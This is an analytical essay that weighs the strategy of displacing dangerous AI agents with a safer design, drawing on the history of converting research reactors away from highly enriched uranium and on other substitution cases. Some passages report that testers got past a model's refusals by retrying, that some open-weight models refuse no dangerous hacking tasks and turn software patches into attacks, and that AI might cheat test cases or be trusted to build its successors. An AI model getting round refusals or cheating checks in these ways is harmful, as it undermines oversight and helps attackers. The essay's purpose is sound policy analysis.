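The United States has spent almost fifty years trying to get research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, to stop using highly enriched uranium, and some still do. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium contains less, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) explains that about 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent is enough for a simple bomb. A theft from one badly guarded site could therefore supply the material for a bomb.

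In 1955 the United States offered other countries the safer reactor fuel, enriched to 20 per cent, but in 1958 it began exporting highly enriched fuel, mainly because reactors performed better with it. In 1978 it started a programme to reverse this. The programme settled on fuel enriched to just below 20 per cent because much lower enrichment would have made the reactors produce more plutonium, which can also be used in bombs.

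A 1992 US law, reproduced in Argonne National Laboratory's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1992), let regulators license an export of highly enriched uranium for a research reactor only if no low-enriched alternative was usable in that reactor, the recipient promised to switch once one was, and the US government was developing one. An alternative counted as usable if it allowed the large majority of planned work without "a large percentage increase in the total cost" of running the reactor, a test much like a legal maximum on the alignment tax.

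The rule for medical isotopes followed the strategy even more closely. Molybdenum-99 is the source of a tracer that American doctors use in more than 40,000 procedures a day. As late as 2016, 75 per cent of production used highly enriched uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Isotope supplies allow USA to stop HEU exports*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, gave producers money and technical help to convert. In December 2021 the government certified that the world could make enough of the isotope without highly enriched uranium, which triggered a uranium export ban that Congress had already ordered. The last major producer, in Belgium, finished converting in 2023 (NNSA (2023)). The ban took effect only once there was enough of the safer product for everyone, unlike New Jersey's smart gun law, which a single sale would have triggered.

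By September 2025, the programme had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 research reactors and isotope plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) reports that 33 countries and Taiwan no longer had any highly enriched uranium, and that nearly 7 tons of it had left civilian use.

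The total of 111 somewhat overstates what the programme achieved. The National Academies found that the programme had caused very few of the shutdowns, since most of those reactors closed because they were obsolete, no longer needed or too expensive. The programme also counted a reactor as converted once operators had inserted a single low-enriched fuel assembly. By that standard, the University of Michigan converted its reactor in 1981, but its spent highly enriched fuel stayed on site until 1987.

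### The last reactors

Progress slowed as the programme reached the harder cases. It converted 3.6 reactors a year between 2004 and 2008 but 1.5 a year over the next six years. In 2004 officials expected to finish by 2013, but in 2014 they expected to finish by 2035, partly because they had added reactors to the list.

In 2016, 74 civilian reactors still used highly enriched uranium or were due to, and 32 of them were in Russia. Seven reactors accounted for 80 per cent of annual use. Six of the seven each used more than 25 kilograms a year, the amount at which the International Atomic Energy Agency can no longer rule out a bomb. The remaining users were therefore far from average, which fits the selection argument. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* says that many of the remaining reactors have demanding requirements that no approved low-enriched fuel can meet,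 so malice was not why their operators had kept using highly enriched uranium.

New fuels take a long time to develop. Kyoto University converted two reactor cores in 2025 after a decade of international work on a suitable fuel (NNSA). Belgium's BR2 reactor still ran on American uranium enriched to 93 per cent when its operator applied for permission to switch, according to *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of nuclear experts.

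Other holdouts persist for political reasons. Russia ended an agreement with the United States to study converting Russian reactors, according to Physics World's *US unfazed by Russia ending reactor co-operation*. International experts could not say how many civilian reactors North Korea had. New users have also appeared. Zhang (2026) reports that Russia supplied highly enriched fuel for China's first CFR-600 breeder reactor. The second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, and an industry source says it uses Russian fuel too.

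The programme never covered nuclear weapons. IPFM estimates that about 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of unused highly enriched uranium are in weapons or available for them. Converting civilian reactors does almost nothing to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It is still worthwhile because it reduces the risk of theft by terrorists, since universities usually guard their uranium less well than armies do.

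Most reactors need new fuel, so a supplier can make the next delivery depend on a promise to convert. But an open-weight model needs no resupply, so its developer has nothing to withhold after releasing it.

### Who would go on using dangerous AI

Different groups would keep using dangerous AI for different reasons, and each requires a different response.

| Remaining use | Can a market reach it? | Can one country's law reach it? | Does it need an agreement between states? |
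|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that choose open-weight agents for their price | Yes, if the safer system is as cheap to run | Largely | Not necessarily |
| People who want a model without safeguards | No | New domestic releases and large hosting companies, but not private copies | Yes, for releases abroad |
| Models that laboratories use only internally | Barely | Yes | Yes, if foreign rivals do the same |
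| Military agents | No | Only those of its own armed forces | Yes |
| Deliberate misuse of a safer design | No | Partly, through access rules and prosecution | Yes, if governments misuse it |

Many users of open-weight models are in the first group. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a software executive attributed a surge in the use of open-weight models to the high price of leading models. Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. These customers don't choose a model because it is dangerous, and they would probably switch to a safer one if it were cheap enough.

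A market for safer AI offers nothing to someone who wants help with an attack. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October. Unless a law also stops new releases, attackers will therefore soon have the abilities that frontier agents have today. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year, so restricting access to large data centres would not stop attackers for long.

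Safeguards barely hindered testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying a few more times. In a separate evaluation, the non-profit SaferAI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

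The number of users could also be very large. If a million people had such a model and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63 per cent. An American or European law could stop domestic companies from releasing the next dangerous model, but it would achieve little without China's agreement, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

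### Laboratories, armies and misuse

Agents that AI companies use only internally have very few users, but each user may pose a much higher risk. A company's newest model is usually its most capable, and the company may give it access to the code and computers used to build the next one. Bengio told Wiblin that using untrusted AI to design its successors was the "most crazy, dangerous bet" under way.

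Customers cannot reject a model that a company uses only internally. The company might switch to a safer design if it were equally good at research, but a company in a race has a strong reason to keep a dangerous model that gives it even a small advantage. A ban on sales alone could make this worse, because companies could still use the model privately after their customers lost access to it. The law has a better chance here than with open-weight models, because the companies are few and well known and need large data centres. It would have to restrict the use of a dangerous system as well as its sale, which current laws on frontier AI mostly do not do.

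The strategy would be harder to apply to armies. A government is unlikely to give up a military advantage because a safer product is cheaper, and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests that it may punish a supplier for offering less. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Any limit would probably have to be mutual, and each government would need a way to check that the others were complying. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but they would find it much harder to establish which model a weapon runs or what goals that model has. Bengio wants more research on verification for this reason.

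The last group would use the safer product itself to do harm. The safety theorem for Scientist AI does not cover misuse, and someone with a copy could remove the guardrail. Bengio has become more worried about misuse as he has become more confident in his design. He now thinks people may be more likely to use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than to lose control of it by accident. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that LawZero's board will help decide whom to share its work with. Publishing everything would avoid a monopoly but would also help anyone who wanted a powerful, obedient system for bad purposes.

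### Using safer AI for defence

Supporters can reasonably answer some of these problems by arguing that a widely used safer AI could help protect everyone from the dangerous systems that remain, including those used by people whom no market, law or treaty can reach. In the formula, cutting each user's chance of causing a disaster lowers the risk about as much as cutting the number of users by the same proportion. With 100 users and a 0.5 per cent chance each, the yearly risk is 39 per cent. If better defences stopped nine out of ten disasters, it would fall to 5 per cent, the same as if only 10 users remained.

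Governments already rely on this idea in computer security. AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months between closed and open-weight models, and describes it as time for defenders with access to the best models to prepare. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

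However, the models that give defenders this lead are themselves frontier agents. If a law replaced them with a safer system more than 4 to 7 months behind, attackers using open-weight models could have better tools than defenders. At the average rate at which AI prices fall, a lead of that size equals a cost advantage of roughly 2.4 to 4.5 times. Defenders with larger budgets could pay a higher price, but they couldn't make up for an ability that the safer system lacked altogether.

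Defence also depends partly on the weakest participant. One good defender can find a software flaw for everyone, but every organisation has to install the repair. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published repairs for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Software companies could respond by shipping repairs faster. A new disease would be much harder to defend against, because even if a safer AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions while the disease spread.

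## Whether the safer product can arrive in time

A safer AI could arrive after dangerous agents have caused a catastrophe. It could also arrive after developers and customers have committed so much to those agents that even a better product would struggle to replace them.

### How an early lead can last

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model in which a technology can win because it was early rather than because it was best. The model applies to technologies with increasing returns, where each new user makes the product cheaper or more useful for the next one. Buyers arrive in random order, and some naturally prefer one technology while others prefer its rival. If enough early buyers happen to prefer the same technology, it can get so far ahead that every later buyer chooses it, including those who would otherwise have preferred the other. Arthur called this lock-in.

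Suppose cautious businesses value a safer AI system 10 more than an agent, other businesses value the agent 10 more, and each existing customer adds 1 to a product's value. Once agents are more than 10 customers ahead, cautious businesses buy agents too. If agents are 50 ahead, a government would have to pay the next cautious buyer about 40 to choose the safer system. The payment falls by 1 with each sale, so cutting the lead to 10 costs about 820 if only cautious businesses are buying. If agents are 100 ahead, it costs about 4,100, or five times as much for twice the lead.

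AI agents have several sources of increasing returns. Chipmakers design chips for the kinds of neural network that companies already use, programmers write software for existing agents, and revenue from one model pays for the next. Scientist AI could use the same chips and networks, but it would not inherit the software and working habits that customers have built around agents.

### The reactor that came first

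Nuclear power is a standard example of lock-in. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan traced the success of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. Engineers in the early 1950s were also considering reactors that used gas, heavy water or liquid metal. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, partly because the reactors were compact. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it adapted a naval design, and the plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. General Electric and Westinghouse then sold light-water plants at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost money on them, but the industry gained experience with light water that it lacked with rival designs. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

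Cowan wrote that people considered light-water reactors inferior to other designs, and he attributed their success largely to the Navy's head start. That head start is well documented, but it is much less certain that light water was inferior. Nobody knows what gas-cooled reactors would have cost if builders had had as much practice with them. Britain kept building them, and a series of its stations finished years late and well over budget. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well enough to find buyers abroad, so light water never took the whole market.

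The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that inferior technologies often win through lock-in, because anyone who sees a better option can profit by investing in it. Their argument is weaker when the better option's main advantage is safety, because an investor cannot charge most of the people who benefit.

### Britain changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the best-documented attempt at the strategy, and frontier models overtook part of it within eighteen months. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI that could write the world models and proofs a gatekeeper needs.

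ARIA cancelled that phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had already thought he would probably select no team, because he now expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive "soon by default". When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, he quickly agreed.

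The £18 million went to the programme's software tools instead. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, replaced Dalrymple's thesis with a new one. She wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would work on societal resilience instead. It is now building open-source tools that should let large numbers of AI agents produce software that is mathematically proven correct. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall, proven correct, for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme ends in late 2027.

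This is strong evidence about speed, since Dalrymple's original model supposed a safe path of 10 to 13 years and his own programme could not keep to its plan for two. It is much weaker evidence about whether the idea would work. ARIA dropped the specialised AI because it expected ordinary AI to do the same work soon, not because a gatekeeper had been tried on a frontier model and failed. That reason is encouraging for the engineering, and ARIA described its conviction in the vision as "unchanged".

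Consensus is looking less likely, which is a more serious setback, at least for the middle version of the strategy, which needs the main players to agree. The strong version depends far less on their agreement.

The new programme also no longer tries to replace dangerous AI. Its tools complement agents and become more useful as agents improve. Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will train their next models with these tools, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases. Ammann lists as an open question whether one can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

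### LawZero's money

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). By August it had raised more than $35 million (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026).

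That September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to Soltys (2026). The announcement matched Bengio's hope in April of raising hundreds of millions with government support.

Wiblin reports that a frontier-scale model would need billions of dollars. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and spending by the leading laboratories has grown a great deal since. The Canadian and German commitment to LawZero totals about 4 per cent of that $5 billion, and LawZero will presumably spend it over several years.

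The same amount of money buys a better model each year. Suppose a frontier model costs $3 billion to develop and LawZero can spend $200 million on one. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, LawZero could afford to match today's frontier in about two years, but its rivals would have better models by then.

But even without a frontier model, LawZero can test its idea on small models or build a guardrail for other companies' agents. C$300 million may well be enough for a convincing demonstration. To build a replacement for those agents, it would still have to persuade a company or several governments to spend ten times as much.

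### How far the frontier moves in two years

In April 2026 Bengio described the work LawZero needed to do in "the coming year or two", mostly engineering to build the system and show that it works. Measurements by the non-profit METR offer a way to estimate how much AI could improve in that time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours. Between 2019 and 2025 horizons had doubled about every 7 months (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

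| Length of project | At one doubling every 7 months | At one doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 doublings (3 times as long) | 3.3 doublings (10 times) |
| 2 years | 3.4 doublings (11 times) | 6.7 doublings (100 times) |
| 3.5 years, the length of Safeguarded AI | 6 doublings (64 times) | 11.7 doublings (about 3,300 times) |

If the faster trend lasted two more years, the best models could do tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. LawZero would have to compete with those models, and it can't plan for them very precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model had raised the longest horizon from about 5 hours to 12, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities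 (again)*). METR's November figure is close to her original guess, but it comes from newer and harder tasks, so the two can't be compared directly.

The estimated doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error of that size equals only about four months of progress at the present pace. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so some early doublings required little improvement in AI, though today's horizons are far above that range.

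A bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison relies on converting one index of AI ability into another, a step critics have questioned.

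METR found that models are weaker where success is hard to check. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If agents remain poor at messy office work, customers will come to depend on them more slowly, giving LawZero more time to win them over. But it is easy to check whether a cyberattack has worked, so agents could become dangerous hackers well before they become good at office work.

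### Reasons to try anyway

Wiblin raised the concern that the safer product might arrive too late with Bengio, who replied that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying made the attempt worthwhile. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make a late product useful. Supporters have several more specific answers.

The most practical argument that the safer product can arrive in time is that Scientist AI reuses existing network designs, training methods and much of the same data, so LawZero does not have to repeat decades of work. This assumes that someone can label the data reliably on an enormous scale and that the new training objective works well with the old networks. It also assumes that LawZero can learn what its rivals have discovered. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most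 of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that confidential details could help its competitors move faster. A safer design that depends on published methods may therefore always be somewhat behind.

Alternatively, a company losing the current race might gamble on a different design. For example, a laboratory with a 2 per cent chance of leading the market with ordinary agents and a 5 per cent chance with Scientist AI would do better to switch, whereas a leader with a 40 per cent chance with ordinary agents would not. Bengio found the idea plausible when Wiblin suggested it, but it was not clear which company would do this. The company would have to be far behind yet able to spend billions. LawZero has mentioned working with the Canadian developer Cohere, which Patriquin reports is worth US$6.8 billion, so a frontier-scale attempt could cost much of what the company is worth.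 Governments may be more likely to take the gamble. Bengio thinks middle powers such as Canada and Britain could overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety.

AI could also do much of the unfinished work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, though he thinks shortages of computing power could still slow it later. If LawZero doubled its own speed, two years of work would take one. But if frontier progress also doubled in speed, horizons would double every 1.8 months, and the same 6.7 doublings would pass before Scientist AI was ready. AI labour would therefore improve LawZero's chances of finishing in time only if it helped LawZero more than its rivals. The opposite seems more likely, because the leading laboratories have more computing power and can use their newest models before anyone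 else.

Some of the remaining work does suit AI. LawZero could accept a proof from a model it did not trust, provided a simple program checked the proof. Letting such a model label the training data would be much riskier, because subtle errors in the labels could undermine the guarantee.

### After a serious accident

A partly finished design could be valuable as a fallback, as in the weak version of the strategy, if a serious accident turned people against today's agents. Suppose voters would accept a ban on dangerous agents for only two years without a replacement. A design far enough along to be finished in that time could save the ban. DuPont's early work on CFC substitutes was useful in this way, because the company already had a list of candidates when the ozone hole revived the threat of regulation.

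This reply assumes an accident bad enough to change policy but mild enough for society to recover. It also assumes that people would respond by switching to a safer design. In 1979, a light-water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A helium-cooled reactor that would heat up much more slowly in an accident began commercial operation that year at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, but American utilities did not adopt the design. Regulators required changes to the light-water plants, utilities kept cancelling orders for new ones, and the Colorado reactor closed in 1989 after years of breakdowns. AI laboratories might likewise patch their existing agents after an accident, especially if the alternative was still unreliable.

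### How long earlier substitutions took

Most of the earlier substitutions took far longer than LawZero's one or two years, even though the safer product often existed at the start.

| Case | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | New pill replaces the old one in shipments, 2010 | Old pill almost gone | Less than 1 |
| Car exhaust | Clean Air Act, 1970 | Converters on most new American cars, 1975 models | About 5 |
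| Web encryption | Free automatic certificates, 2015 | Chrome warns all users by default, 2026 | 11 |
| Matches | Sesquisulfide match, late 1890s | US law against white phosphorus, 1912 | About 14 |
| Leaded petrol in the US | Larger stations must sell unleaded, 1974 | Ban for road vehicles, after 1995 | 21 |
| Research reactors | US conversion programme, 1978 | Unfinished in 2026 | 48 so far |

Part of the delay came from old equipment. Drivers kept their cars for years, and some reactors needed fuels that nobody had developed. AI has less of this problem, because a laboratory can replace the model behind its service in a day and run the new one on the same chips. OxyContin is probably the best precedent for such a replacement, since a single company controlled the product and stopped shipping the old version. Customers would still have to adapt their software and habits, and open-weight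 models would remain in use.

Development and politics could take much longer. If LawZero needed two years to finish a competitive system, customers needed six months to switch and legislators needed two more years to pass a ban, the whole process would take four and a half years. That is 15 doublings at METR's current rate and nearly 8 at the older rate. A law that slowed frontier development would give the safer product more time, but legislators would have to pass it before the product was ready, when they would be least willing to under the strategy's assumptions.
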